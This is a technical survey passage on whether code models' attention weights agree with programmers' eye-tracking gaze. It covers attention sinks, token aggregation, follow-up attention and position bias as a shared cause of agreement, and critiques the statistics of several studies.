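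Copy attention and regular attention can give very different maps. Pradel and Paltenghi compared developers' attention with that of a transformer that names methods, and found a correlation of 0.47 for the model's copy attention and −0.20 for its regular attention. In SequenceR, by contrast, Huber and colleagues found that copy and regular attention correlated with each other at 0.89. Because a repaired line repeats most of the buggy one, SequenceR's regular attention plausibly also concentrates on tokens to copy.

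### Attention sinks

The markers that collected weight in CodeBERT are examples of attention sinks, tokens that receive far more attention than their content warrants. *Surgery* (2026) describes them as ubiquitous in small and large language models. One explanation, which *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) attributes to Xiao and colleagues, is that softmax forces a head's weights to sum to one, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant, and training leads the model to put it on a token where it does little harm. Saad and Sharma interpret CodeBERT's markers the same way. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) adds that a sink keeps the vectors of different tokens from blending too much.

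The sink is usually the first token. According to *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, the sink is the start marker if training always included one, and the first ordinary token if the model was trained without one. In the square-root function, the first ordinary token is `public`, which programmers have little reason to study.

Discarding the start marker does not remove every sink. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) reports others that form in the middle layers, based on experiments with 11 families of models. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that a word repeated many times can draw about as much attention as the first token in intermediate layers. Long runs of identical symbols in code, such as those in decorative comments, might have the same effect.

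A sink distorts a comparison with gaze more when the units of code are larger. If two maps rank $n$ pieces of code identically and a sink then moves the lowest piece in one map to the top, their rank correlation falls from 1 to $1 - 6/(n+1)$. For 200 tokens that is 0.97, a negligible loss, but for 20 lines it is 0.71. A sink distorts shares of attention even more. If `public` took 60% of the weight, no other line could have more than 40%, however relevant it was to the model's output.

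Correcting for attention sinks adds more choices. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026), which uses attention weights in training, sets the weights of a fixed number of initial tokens to the average and rescales the rest. In the translation model NLLB-200, the sinks are language tags and punctuation, and *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* recommends filtering them out by type. That would be risky for code, because removing all punctuation from the square-root function would also remove the minus sign in the faulty expression.

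### From model tokens to code tokens and lines

Tokenizers often split identifiers, so a researcher has to combine the fragments' weights. Suppose `approx` is split into two fragments with weights of 0.07 and 0.03, while `x` stays whole with a weight of 0.06. Adding the fragments' weights ranks `approx` above `x`, at 0.10, but averaging them ranks it below, at 0.05. Saad and Sharma average the weights, while Brandl, Eberle and colleagues take the maximum in *Do Transformer Models Show Similar Attention Patterns to Task-Specific Human Gaze?* (2022). Adding favors long or unusual names, because tokenizers split them into more fragments. Averaging can hide a strong weight on one fragment.

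Paltenghi and colleagues compare maps character by character and divide each token's weight equally among its characters. If `epsilon` is a single token with a weight of 0.14, each of its seven letters gets 0.02, less than a `>` with a weight of 0.05. They give every character near a fixation the full duration of that fixation, rather than dividing it. Long tokens are therefore made paler in the attention map but not in the gaze map, which may lower the measured agreement.

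Recoder works on a syntax tree, so its attention weights have to be converted from nodes to tokens, and this conversion affects a finding about operators. Huber and colleagues divide the attention on each node equally among the tokens it covers. In their example, the expression `a + b` is one node, and `a` and `b` are nodes of their own beneath it. If the expression has a weight of 15, each of the three tokens gets 5. The tokens `a` and `b` also get any attention on their own nodes, but the plus sign has no node of its own, so an operator can never rank above the names on either side of it. Huber and colleagues suggest that the low weight on operators may be a blind spot of both repair models. The conversion accounts for at least part of the low weight in Recoder, but it cannot explain the same result in SequenceR, which does not use a tree.

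Summing attention over each line, as LineVul does, favors long lines. If a model spread its attention evenly over every token of the square-root function, the buggy `while` line would rank first because it has 14 tokens, two more than the line below. Total gaze time has the same bias. A programmer and a model that both spread their attention evenly would agree perfectly on the ranking of the lines, but only because of line length. Averaging over the tokens in each line, for both maps, removes this bias, but a line that contains only a closing brace can then rank first if the brace is an attention sink.

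### Choosing a method by its fit to gaze

Many methods are defensible, but agreement with programmers' gaze is the wrong criterion for deciding which map explains the model. It was the right criterion for Paltenghi and colleagues because they wanted to predict eye movements. They ranked ten attention-based methods by how well each predicted which line a developer would look at next. Their own method, follow-up attention, ranked first. It tracks how attention shifts from one layer to the next.

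Part of the problem is that choosing the highest-scoring method inflates its score. If ten methods all had a true correlation of 0.20 with gaze, and independent measurement errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best of them would score about 0.28 on average. Real methods share attention weights, so their errors are correlated and the inflation is probably smaller.

The larger problem is that choosing a method by its agreement with gaze favors plausible maps, even if they misrepresent the model. If Pintore and colleagues' detector depends on `memcpy`, a researcher who chose this way would discard a method that correctly highlighted that call in favor of one that highlighted `strcpy`. High agreement would then partly result from the selection, and it would hide the defect in the detector that the map should have exposed.

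Brandl and colleagues show how much the choice can change the result. They used recordings of 12 people reading English sentences, some to judge the sentiment of film reviews and some to find relations between people or things in Wikipedia text. Averaging the attention weights in the last layer of BERT, the language model whose design CodeBERT follows, gave weak or no correlation with gaze. Attention flow from the same model gave correlations of roughly 0.4 to 0.6. Even when they picked the best-fitting last-layer head for each sentence, it generally did worse than flow.

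They then tested whether maps that fit gaze better were also better at identifying the words the model needed. They gave versions of BERT trained for the two tasks only the top-ranked words from each map, added more words in order, and tracked the probability of the correct answer. Maps from two small networks restored this probability more effectively than any attention flow, although they matched gaze less closely. These maps came from other models and a different attribution method, and they concentrated on fewer words, which helps in this test. The result therefore doesn't show that fitting gaze makes a map less faithful, only that a map can fit gaze better and still be worse at finding the words BERT needs. On the Wikipedia task, human gaze itself was the next most effective ranking after the two networks' maps, so fit and faithfulness don't always diverge.

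Selecting the method on one set of programs and reporting agreement on another would remove the statistical inflation but would still favor plausible maps, because gaze would remain the selection criterion. Researchers who want to use gaze as a check need to choose the extraction method before comparing any of its maps with gaze. They could choose the method whose maps best predict the effect of removing tokens from other programs, as in Abnar and Zuidema's placeholder test for sentences.

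## How closely attention weights match programmers on code

Itoh, Kubo and colleagues (2019) made one of the earliest comparisons of a code model's attention with a programmer's gaze in *Towards Generation of Visual Attention Map for Source Code*. They tracked the eyes of one research student with little Java experience and compared the recording with the attention of code2vec, a network that predicts a function's name from paths through its syntax tree. For a 20-line program that counts how often a word occurs in a text, they reported a score of 0.85. This is roughly the chance that a spot the student looked at has a higher attention value than one the student did not look at, so 0.5 would mean no relation.

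A score of 0.85 is weaker evidence of a match than it seems. The student scanned the whole program without any clear focus, while the attention map highlighted a few tokens such as `if` and `while`. But both the gaze and the map were mostly on text rather than on blank parts of the screen, which can raise the score. Itoh and colleagues cropped the image to reduce this effect, but short lines of code still leave much of a square image empty. A map that shaded every token equally might have scored nearly as well.

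Two later studies collected far more data, but they used unblurring interfaces instead of eye trackers.

### Naming methods

Pradel and Paltenghi published the first of these studies in 2021. They took 250 methods from ten Java projects, removed the names, and asked programmers to supply them after seeing the bodies. They planned for five people to see each method and screened out participants whose answers looked like random guesses. The dataset has 1,508 attention maps from 91 people.

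The convolutional network from 2016 and a transformer did the same task. Both can copy words from a method's body into its name, so each has a regular attention map and a copy attention map. The table shows the mean Spearman correlations that Pradel and Paltenghi report between these maps and the programmers' maps.

| Attention map | All methods | Methods with F1 of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, copy | 0.49 | 0.55 |
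| Transformer, copy | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Convolutional network, regular | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| Transformer, regular | −0.20 | 0.02 |

F1 here measures how well the words in the predicted name match those in the real one. If a network predicts `getState` for a method called `updateState`, it gets one of two words right and scores 0.5, just enough for the second column.

Copy attention should match programmers better because choosing a word to copy is much like naming a method. One example in the study is a method whose real name is `updateState`. Its body checks and changes the status of an object called `state`, and that word occurs seven times. A programmer looking for a good name will probably spend time on `state`, and a network has to put its copy attention there to copy half of the name. Braces and semicolons can never be part of a name, so focusing on them would be of little use to either the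 programmer or the network.

Training also affects copy attention and regular attention differently. A copy weight enters directly into the output probability, so training rewards the network for putting weight on the right word. With regular attention, many different patterns can lead to the same name. *A Convolutional Attention Network for Extreme Summarization of Source Code* reports that copy attention was much more concentrated than regular attention, and suggests that the different training signals are the reason.

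Copy attention does not show everything the network used. The word `update` does not occur in the body of `updateState`, so a network would have to infer it from the series of status changes. The same paper describes a method, `reverseRange`, that the network named correctly although neither word appeared in the code. The researchers attribute this to the code's structure. In another example, the network recognized the operator `==` and predicted that the name would begin with `is`. Copy attention cannot explain any of these predictions, because the words were not in the code to be copied.

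The transformer's correlation of −0.20 means that its regular attention tended to rank tokens higher when programmers spent less time on them. Pradel and Paltenghi show an example in which the model "wastes" attention on syntax. That word assumes that the programmers' priorities would also suit the model. A programmer can see from the indentation where a block ends, but a model that receives only a sequence of tokens has to rely on the braces. Weight on a brace could be useful to the model, or it could have little effect on the name. The correlation with programmers doesn't show which.

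### Repairing bugs

Huber and colleagues applied the same approach to program repair in 2023. Each of their 27 developers received four bugs and had about 15 minutes for each. The editor highlighted the buggy line in yellow and allowed changes only there. The researchers removed ten sessions in which participants admitted using outside help, such as Stack Overflow or GitHub Copilot, which left 98 sessions, or five to seven for each of the 16 bugs.

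The study compared the developers with two models: SequenceR, which writes a complete replacement line, and Recoder, which makes a series of edits to the code's syntax tree.

| Maps compared | Mean Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
| Two developers | 0.56 |
| Developer and Recoder | 0.44 |
| Developer and SequenceR | 0.35 |
| Recoder and SequenceR | 0.27 |

Both models agree with developers to some extent, but SequenceR gives 67.1% of its attention to the buggy line and Recoder only 12.7%, compared with 36.8% for developers. Developers spent some of their time on that line typing, since most edits came in the last quarter of a session, when their attention to the line also rose sharply.

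Huber and colleagues suggest that the difference between the models comes from the form of their output. SequenceR has to reproduce most of the buggy line to change a few tokens, while Recoder can leave the rest alone. The two shares may therefore reflect how each model writes a repair more than how it decides what to change.

Two such different maps can both correlate with a developer's because a rank correlation compares only the order of the tokens, not how much attention each one gets. Suppose a function has 20 tokens, including two on the buggy line, and two maps rank all 20 in the same order with those two first. One map could give the two tokens 67% of the total and the other could give them 13%, and $\rho$ would still be 1. Recoder's 12.7% may also be a larger share than it appears, because the programs average 24 lines and a typical line would get about 4% if attention were even.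 All three maps probably give the buggy line more than an even share, which is enough to produce some agreement.

The two models' maps correlate with each other at only 0.27, close to what we would expect if all developers shared one pattern of attention and the maps had nothing else in common. The expected correlation is then the product of the models' correlations with developers, divided by the human-human correlation to correct for individual variation: $0.44 \times 0.35 / 0.56 = 0.28$. The match could be a coincidence, since the formula is only approximate for ranks and the data had gone through a questionable filter. But it is consistent with a few features of the code influencing every map in the same direction, whatever else affects each reader or model.

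### Names, strings and operators

The kind of token is one such feature. Both studies measured its effect with distance from uniformity, which compares the attention a kind of token receives with what it would receive if attention were spread evenly. In the square-root function, 15 of the 49 tokens (31%) are identifiers. If they received 46% of a map's total attention, the ratio would be about 1.5. Huber and colleagues use this ratio, so 1 means an even share. Pradel and Paltenghi set an even share at 0 and no attention at −1, so the same result would be about 0.5.

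In the naming study, programmers gave identifiers more than an even share of their attention. They also treated strings as important, while the models gave strings little attention. The programmers' interest in strings seems natural, because an error message often describes in plain English what a method does. In the repair study, Recoder's attention favored identifiers, as the developers' did, but it also favored types and literal values. Developers and both models gave little attention to modifiers such as `public`.

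Both models gave operators low weight, but this does not establish the blind spot that Huber and colleagues suspect, because a model's repair might still change if someone altered the minus sign in `x - approx`.

A correlation over all tokens can hide a difference like the one over strings. Suppose a method has 50 tokens, one of them a string that explains the method's purpose. If a programmer ranks the string first, a model ranks it last, and they order the other 49 tokens identically, $\rho$ is still 0.88.

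More importantly, a shared preference for identifiers can produce substantial agreement on its own. Two maps that rank every identifier above every other token, but are otherwise random, contain no information about which identifiers matter. If identifiers make up a proportion $p$ of the tokens, the expected correlation between the maps is still about $3p(1-p)$. For the square-root function this is 0.64, which is higher than the average correlation between two developers in the repair study.

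Real preferences are weaker, so a more general formula is useful. Let $q_1$ be the chance that a randomly chosen identifier outranks a randomly chosen token of another kind in the first map, and $q_2$ the same chance in the second. If the maps have nothing else in common,

$$\rho \approx 12\,p(1-p)\left(q_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(q_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

The expected correlation for the square-root function is 0.41 when both chances are 0.9, and 0.23 when both are 0.8. A value near Recoder's 0.44 could therefore arise even if the variables the model treated as relevant to the bug were unrelated to those the developers considered relevant.

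Recoder may agree with developers more than SequenceR does partly because its input includes the program's syntax tree. Huber and colleagues point out that developers can see a program's structure from its indentation and Recoder gets it from the tree, so neither needs to study curly brackets. SequenceR has to work out the structure from the tokens. If so, Recoder's higher score depends partly on the format of its input, and a model could gain the same advantage without reasoning about bugs more like a developer.

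Researchers can check for this effect by computing the correlation separately within each kind of token. In the hypothetical case above, the correlation among identifiers alone would be zero. If it stayed high for a real model, the map would at least distinguish relevant from irrelevant variables as programmers do. Names carry much of a program's meaning and a model may well rely on them, so a preference for identifiers is not necessarily an error. But the preference would appear on almost any program, so it does little to explain why the model produced a particular output.

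### Discarding weak correlations

The averages in the repair study have a statistical problem, because Huber and colleagues left out every pair of maps whose Spearman correlation had a p-value above 0.05. The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least as strong as the observed one if the two rankings were unrelated.

For a function of 49 tokens, this rule removes all correlations between about −0.28 and 0.28. Suppose five developers' maps correlate with a model's map at 0.50, 0.35, 0.15, 0.05 and −0.05. The average is 0.20, but the filter keeps only the first two values, which average 0.43. The three discarded values are valid measurements of cases in which the model and the developer hardly agreed, so an average meant to show how much they agree should include them.

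Most correlations between developers are probably well above the cutoff, so their average of 0.56 should be only slightly too high. The models' correlations with developers are lower, so the filter removes more of them and raises their averages more. This tends to make the models look closer to developers than they are. The cutoff also depends on program length, so a correlation of 0.15 is significant and kept for a program with 200 tokens but could be removed for a shorter one.

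The ranking of the comparisons is more trustworthy than the values. Huber and colleagues also computed the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions and, unlike a rank correlation, depends on amounts. They report consistent results but focused on Spearman's coefficient because the divergence has no p-value, which the filter requires. Reporting the average over all pairs, with an interval to show its uncertainty, would have avoided the problem.

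Human-human agreement was lower than 0.56 in all three sets of eye-tracking recordings that Su and McMillan used, which is another reason for caution about that figure. Different tasks and calculations may account for some of the gap. The yellow highlight in the repair study probably also raised agreement, since it directed all developers to the same line.

### Agreement and success

Both studies suggest that models do better when their attention is more like a programmer's. Pradel and Paltenghi base this on the methods the models named accurately, where all four correlations are higher. The averages for all methods include these, so the gap between accurately and inaccurately named methods must be larger than the table shows. For example, if the models named 40% of the methods accurately, the correlation for the convolutional network's copy attention would be 0.55 on those methods and 0.45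 on the rest.

The difficulty of the methods could explain much of the link between agreement and accuracy. Pradel and Paltenghi found that the models did worse on non-trivial methods, so the accurate group presumably contains many trivial ones. A method containing only `return name;` is easy to call `getName` and has little to look at except `name`. Programmers and models would tend to agree on such a method, and the models would tend to get it right, even if agreement had no influence on accuracy. Comparing accurate and inaccurate predictions on methods of similar length and difficulty would separate the two explanations.

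A model's attention does not have to match programmers' attention for the model to name methods well. On the methods the transformer named well, its regular attention had an average correlation of 0.02 with programmers' attention, which is close to none.

The evidence from program repair is weaker. Huber and colleagues note that Recoder agreed with developers more than SequenceR did and had outperformed it in earlier tests. But comparing two models can't establish that higher agreement brings more success, and Recoder did not do better in their own experiment. SequenceR fixed six of the 16 bugs and Recoder fixed five. Among each model's top 100 candidates per bug, 1.1% of SequenceR's and 0.9% of Recoder's were correct. These differences are too small to show that SequenceR was better.

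Most of the maps also come from failed repairs. The researchers extracted attention only for each model's most likely prediction, but they counted a bug as fixed if any of its candidates was correct. Each model had two correct patches among its 80 top-five candidates, so at least 14 of its 16 most likely predictions were wrong. Recoder's attention map is also the same for every part of the repair it generates, so it can't show why Recoder chose one edit over another.

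In an eye-tracking study of three models, Paltenghi and colleagues found average correlations of at most 0.23 between developers' gaze and the models' attention. They also compared cases in which the developer and the model both answered correctly with cases in which both were wrong. Gaze and attention agreed significantly more in the correct cases for InCoder, but not for CodeGen or GPT-J, even though CodeGen had the highest share of at least partly correct answers.

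The p-value for InCoder, about $2 \times 10^{-11}$, probably overstates the evidence. An ordinary t-test assumes that the pairs are independent, but the researchers compared every developer's map with every model map for the same question. Each map therefore appears in several pairs, and a single unusual map can affect all of them. The correct and incorrect cases may also have involved different questions, so difficulty is again a possible explanation.

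If better studies found a consistent link between agreement with programmers and model success, it would be some evidence for faithfulness. A faithful attention map should resemble a programmer's when the model uses the relevant code, and a model that uses the relevant code should succeed more often. But an unfaithful map could show the same link. Suppose a model's attention always favors identifiers, whatever its output depends on. Programmers also look mainly at identifiers in short, simple methods, where the model usually succeeds. In long methods, they spread their time over conditions and calls, and the model often fails. Agreement would then predict success well, even though the map never showed what the model relied on.

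A faithful attention map must show the code the model relied on, even when that is the wrong code. In that case, as in the `memcpy` example, the map differs from where a competent programmer looks. Low agreement might help flag a wrong prediction, but it can do so without explaining the prediction.

### Newer models

The correlations from 0.35 to 0.49 come from four networks published between 2016 and 2021, only two of which are transformers. Huber and colleagues wanted to include Codex and ChatGPT but could not get their attention weights because OpenAI had not released the models. Researchers still cannot extract attention from closed models, but they can from any model whose weights are public.

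Recent studies mostly use gaze as training data. Su and McMillan trained a model's attention to match gaze and compared it with other trained predictors, but did not report results for the same model before this training. They cite earlier work for the claim that networks do not naturally attend as people do on specialized tasks such as reading code, but do not test it themselves. Zhang and colleagues also use gaze to improve a model that summarizes code. *EyeMulator* (2025) trains code models on gaze too. It includes an analysis of attention maps, but only as a diagnostic in an appendix. Li and colleagues compared gaze with existing models in 2024, but used a perturbation method instead of attention weights.

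Few if any studies from 2025 or 2026 have focused on how closely the attention of an ordinary, untuned code model matches programmers' gaze. The older correlations are a poor guide to what such a study would find, because newer models are much larger and most have no separate copy attention. Paltenghi and colleagues also found large differences even among three models of similar age. The two trained on code had correlations of about 0.2 with developers, while GPT-J, trained mainly on ordinary text, had 0.04.

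## Reading order and position as a shared cause of agreement

A programmer who reads a file from the top and a model that puts more weight on early tokens will agree to some extent, whatever the code does. Position can therefore create agreement, just as a shared preference for identifiers can. How much it creates depends on how programmers move through code and how a transformer distributes its attention weights.

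### How programmers move through code

People mostly read English prose from left to right and top to bottom. In *Eye Movements in Code Reading* (2015), Busjahn, Bednarik and colleagues tested whether programmers read code the same way. They recorded 14 novices at intervals during a beginners' Java course, and six professionals with 5 to 28 years of programming experience. Everyone read short programs, then answered a question about each, such as what the final value of a variable was. About 80% of the novices' eye movements went forward on English text and 70% on code, compared with 60% for the professionals on code. The professionals also made longer jumps than the novices (3.1 degrees of visual angle on average, compared with 1.9) and looked at fewer of the words in the code (41%, compared with 52%).

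A forward movement can skip any number of lines, so the 60% doesn't mean that professionals mostly read line by line. To compare whole paths, Busjahn and colleagues aligned the sequence of lines each person looked at with two ideal sequences, story order, which runs straight down the page, and execution order, which follows the program as it runs. If we number the square-root function's signature, first guess, `while` line, update and return from 1 to 5, story order is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and execution order with two passes through the loop is 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 4, 3, 5.

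The alignment score adds three points for each matching line and subtracts points for mismatches and gaps. Novices scored about the same for story order (−73) as for execution order (−77). Professionals scored −162 for story order and −90 for execution order, which suggests that they followed the program's logic more than its layout. But these scores are sensitive to the details of the method. One participant's path through a four-line program scored −12 for story order and 2 for execution order, but 24 for both once the researchers allowed the ideal sequences to repeat.

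A bigger problem is that the two groups had only two programs in common. Loops and conditions came late in the novices' course, so most of their programs ran almost straight from top to bottom. The professionals may have jumped around more as they read because their programs did not run in that order.

Peitek, Siegmund and Apel addressed this in *What Drives the Reading Order of Programmers?* (2020). They recount an earlier replication with 33 students reading C++, which found no significant difference between novices and more experienced students, although both groups read code less linearly than prose. Peitek and colleagues compared 12 novices with 19 graduate students, who had been programming for 12 years on average, on the same ten short Java programs. They also scored how linear each program was by adding up the length, in lines, of every jump from a method call to the method it refers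 to, then dividing the total by the average method length. A program with one jump of nine lines and an average method length of 5.5 lines scores 1.64. The ten programs' scores ranged from 0, for those with no jumps, to 20.

The program's linearity had a significant effect on all ten measures of eye movement, and experience on four. Peitek and colleagues conclude that the code itself is the main influence on reading order. This is plausible, but a count of significant results does not measure effect size. Each participant read programs at several levels of linearity, and comparisons within one person can detect smaller effects than comparisons between groups. The less linear programs also tended to be more complex.

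The two studies conflict on how experience affects reading order. In both, the more experienced programmers' eyes moved back up the code more often. But Busjahn and colleagues found that a smaller share of professionals' eye movements stayed on the same line or went down, whereas Peitek and colleagues found a larger share among their graduate students. Peitek and colleagues count this as a successful replication, apparently because their table of earlier results reverses the directions that Busjahn and colleagues reported.

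Later summaries state more confidently that experts read code less linearly than novices. Hauser and colleagues (2024), citing two reviews that cover 44 studies, describe linear reading of code as limited and found mostly among novices. In *From Tokens to Structure*, Su, Brasser and colleagues (2026) call experts' less linear reading a consistent finding, but they overlook the replication with C++ students. It seems safe to say that everyone reads code partly in the order of the page, and that a program's layout affects how both novices and experts read it.

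A gaze map discards the order of fixations, but that order still affects the total viewing time for each part of the code. If a programmer starts at the top three times, reading once to the end, once two thirds of the way and once a third of the way, the top third of the file gets three times as much viewing time as the bottom third, even if it is no more important. Position is also hard to separate from content. Busjahn and colleagues cite a study in which ten developers who were summarizing Java methods looked more at the signature than at the body. A signature is informative and also comes first, so a single file can't show whether its content or its position attracted the gaze.

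The display can impose an order as well. Many AI coding tools reveal code from left to right as the model generates it. In a study by Su and colleagues, 53 participants made fewer and longer fixations on code that appeared gradually than on code that appeared all at once. Gaze recorded during a gradual display has to follow the model's output order to some degree, because programmers can't look at code before it appears.

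### Why a left-to-right model favors early tokens

In a model that generates text from left to right, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, a restriction called the causal mask. The table shows what happens with four tokens if each one spreads its attention evenly over the tokens it can attend to, so the weights contain no information about the code.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
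|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of token 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Weights of token 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Weights of token 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Average received from later tokens | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.25 | – |

The first token has the highest average weight because the tokens just after it divide their weight among only a few tokens. In a file of 200 tokens, the first token receives an average weight of 0.025 from later tokens, and the second-to-last receives 0.005. A programmer whose viewing time declined steadily down the file would have a perfect rank correlation with this map, even though the map reflects only token position.

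Paltenghi and colleagues average over later tokens to avoid penalizing tokens near the end of the file, which fewer tokens can attend to. Averaging reduces the tilt but does not remove it. In the example, summing instead would give 1.08, 0.58 and 0.25. Averaging would remove the tilt if each weight were first multiplied by the number of tokens that the attending token can attend to, because every entry in the example would then be 1.

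Adding layers strengthens the bias toward early tokens. With one layer of evenly spread weights, the last of the four tokens takes a quarter of its content from each token. With two layers, the shares from the first to the fourth input token are 0.52, 0.27, 0.15 and 0.06, because the second and third tokens already contain part of the first. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, prove that the first token's share approaches 1 as the number of layers grows, whatever the input.

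Their proof leaves out the residual connection, which adds each token's earlier content back in at every layer. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, show that stronger residual connections and position encodings that favor nearby tokens both shift influence toward recent tokens. If we mix the weights in the example equally with each token's own content in both layers, the shares become 0.26, 0.19, 0.16 and 0.39. The first and last tokens now have larger shares than the two in the middle, and Herasimchyk and colleagues found similar U-shaped profiles in real language models. The profiles also depend very little on the text. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) reports that after researchers scrambled the words, the profiles of four models still correlated above 0.99 with the originals.

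Some of this pattern reflects how the model actually uses its input. Herasimchyk and colleagues compared their calculated profiles with the measured influence of input tokens on the output in 30 combinations of model and dataset, and the two matched closely. A model can therefore depend more on tokens near the top of a file because of its architecture, while a programmer looks at them because people start reading there. Both maps would be accurate, but their agreement would not show whether the model and the programmer relied on the same code because it was relevant to the task.

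Position can also affect an attention map without affecting the answer. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the order of information strongly affects the answers of models with fewer than 32 billion parameters, but has little effect on models that reason at length before answering. The attention weights of such a model could still favor early tokens. If reordering the code would not change the model's answers, the extra weight on early tokens would misrepresent what those answers depend on.

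### Comparing developers with three language models

*Follow-up Attention* compares models with programmers' paths through code as well as their total viewing times. Paltenghi and colleagues took five programs typical of job interviews, such as the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, and wrote three questions about each. One question is whether two threads could wait for each other forever. Each program had versions in Python, C++ and C#, making 45 tasks in total. Each task is a single file of 26 to 116 lines, with a sentence of context at the top and the question at the bottom.

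The 25 developers completed 92 valid sessions, one per question. Each session lasted about five minutes and included about 600 fixations. CodeGen (16 billion parameters), InCoder (six billion) and GPT-J (six billion) received the same files and wrote answers of up to 100 tokens. Almost 70% of the developers' answers were at least partly correct, compared with 36% to 39% of the models'.

Total viewing time correlated only weakly with attention. The median Spearman correlation was 0.23 for CodeGen, 0.20 for InCoder and 0.04 for GPT-J, and the means were 0.22, 0.19 and 0.07. The viewing times of two developers who had the same question correlated at 0.51 on average. All three models have a causal mask, so the mask alone can't explain why CodeGen's attention matched viewing time better than GPT-J's. The mask also doesn't seem to have created much agreement on these files, perhaps because the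 question at the bottom led developers to look there. Paltenghi and colleagues report no position baseline for this comparison, so it is unclear how much of CodeGen's mean correlation of 0.22 is due to position.

Agreement was significantly higher on C# than on Python for all three models, but CodeGen's answers were no better in C#, with 38% at least partly correct in each language. The programs and questions were the same in both languages, so the programs' logic cannot explain the difference in agreement. Layout might explain it, but so might differences between the developers, since each of them worked in only one language.

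### Recording the path of a developer's gaze

To represent a reading path, Paltenghi and colleagues built a matrix with one entry for every ordered pair of tokens. The entry is large if the developer often looked at token $j$ soon after token $i$, and for a long time:

$$S_{ij} = \sum e^{-\alpha g}\,\frac{1 - e^{-\alpha d}}{\alpha}$$

The sum covers every pair in which a fixation on $i$ comes before one on $j$. For each pair, $g$ is the time from the end of the first fixation to the start of the second, and $d$ is the duration of the second. The exponential reduces the connection as time passes, at a rate $\alpha$ of 0.1. Paltenghi and colleagues chose this value to allow for several seconds of scrolling, which implies that the rate is per second. A 0.3-second fixation on $j$ adds 0.28 if it begins half a second after the fixation on $i$ ends, and 0.11 if ten seconds after.

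Connections weaken slowly, taking about seven seconds to lose half their strength. At two fixations per second, the developer looks at about 14 other places in that time. The matrix therefore describes where a developer looked over roughly the next half minute, more than where they looked next. Lines that a developer viewed often also have strong connections from everywhere in the code, so the matrix contains much of the ordinary gaze map.

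Developers tended to look next at code near where they were already looking, whatever its content. In the distribution Paltenghi and colleagues fitted, half of forward moves covered fewer than about 65 tokens. The direction of a move depended largely on how much of the file was left. In their regression, the chance of moving forward was 94% at the top of the file, 57% halfway down and 19% at the end.

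To separate relevance from closeness, they divided each row of the matrix by the average decline in connection strength with distance. If connections between lines ten apart are typically a quarter as strong as those between adjacent lines, the division quadruples their values relative to those of adjacent lines. A distant line that developers visited unusually often for its distance can then rank first.

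### How follow-up attention works

The model's matrix should likewise indicate which token $j$ comes next after token $i$. Follow-up attention first sums the weights over the heads in each layer. For each token, it then lists the weights that other tokens, called observers, place on that token in that layer. It uses cosine similarity to compare the list for $i$ in one layer with the list for $j$ in a neighboring layer, counting only observers that come after both tokens. The similarity is 1 for lists with the same proportions and 0 for lists with nothing in common. Finally, it adds up the scores over all pairs of neighboring layers.

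For example, suppose three observers place weights of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 on `epsilon` in one layer. In the next, they place 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 on `abs`, and 0.1, 0.7 and 0.1 on `x`. The weights on `epsilon` have a similarity of 0.98 with those on `abs` and 0.33 with those on `x`. Follow-up attention would predict that a developer who looks at `epsilon` is more likely to look next at `abs` than at `x`. The idea is that the same observers have shifted their weight from `epsilon` to `abs`, as a developer's eyes would.

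### What the 47% measures

Paltenghi and colleagues added up the values for each line and compared the matrices row by row, for CodeGen only. They also tested raw weights, with a mirrored version of each. The weights point only backward because of the causal mask, so mirroring copies the value for each pair of tokens into the forward direction too. Their baselines were three simple rules that ignore attention. These predict that the developer will stay near the current position, move to a line that contains an identical token, or move to any earlier position with equal likelihood. The table shows a selection of the results.

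| Prediction of where a developer looks | Mean Spearman correlation | At least one of the top three lines shared |
|---|---|---|
| Another developer's matrix | 0.56 | 42.3% |
| Follow-up attention | 0.49 | 47.0% |
| Position alone | 0.48 | 40.5% |
| First-layer weights, mirrored | 0.44 | 42.3% |
| Maximum weights, mirrored | 0.41 | 44.6% |
| Last-layer weights, mirrored | 0.37 | 34.6% |
| Identical tokens | 0.20 | 31.9% |

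The abstract of *Follow-up Attention* reports that the method predicts the next line a developer will look at with 47% accuracy, but this figure comes from an easier test. For each starting token, the paper compares the three most strongly connected lines in the developer's matrix with the three in the model's matrix. The two sets shared at least one line in 47% of cases and were identical in about 3%.

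Counting every shared line narrows the gaps. Follow-up attention shared 0.66 of its three lines with the developer on average, compared with 0.65 for the mirrored first-layer weights, 0.62 for another developer and 0.59 for position alone. The small lead over another developer is unsurprising because individual developers vary so much. Developers still predicted each other best on the rank correlation, which uses all the lines.

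### Shared layout or shared reasoning

The correlation of 0.49 looks much less impressive next to the 0.48 for position alone, which uses no information about the code or the model. That 0.48 also casts doubt on the correction for closeness. If dividing by the average decline had removed the effect of distance, a prediction based only on distance should have scored near zero.

The effect of mirroring is also consistent with layout as the main cause. Mirroring raised the correlation for maximum weights from near zero to 0.41, although it adds no information about the model. It only lets the weights predict eye movements down the file as well, and a link between two nearby tokens predicts movements well in either direction.

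Early layers agreed most with developers. Follow-up attention from the first two layers alone shared a top-three line with developers in 50.3% of cases, compared with 47.0% for all layers together. The weights in the first layer can depend only on which tokens occur and where, because the model has not yet combined them. Paltenghi and colleagues acknowledge that the early-layer result suggests little processing is needed for agreement, and that the representations of single tokens might even be enough. CodeGen also got 61% of its answers entirely wrong, so its attention could evidently match developers' attention without the model reasoning correctly about the program.

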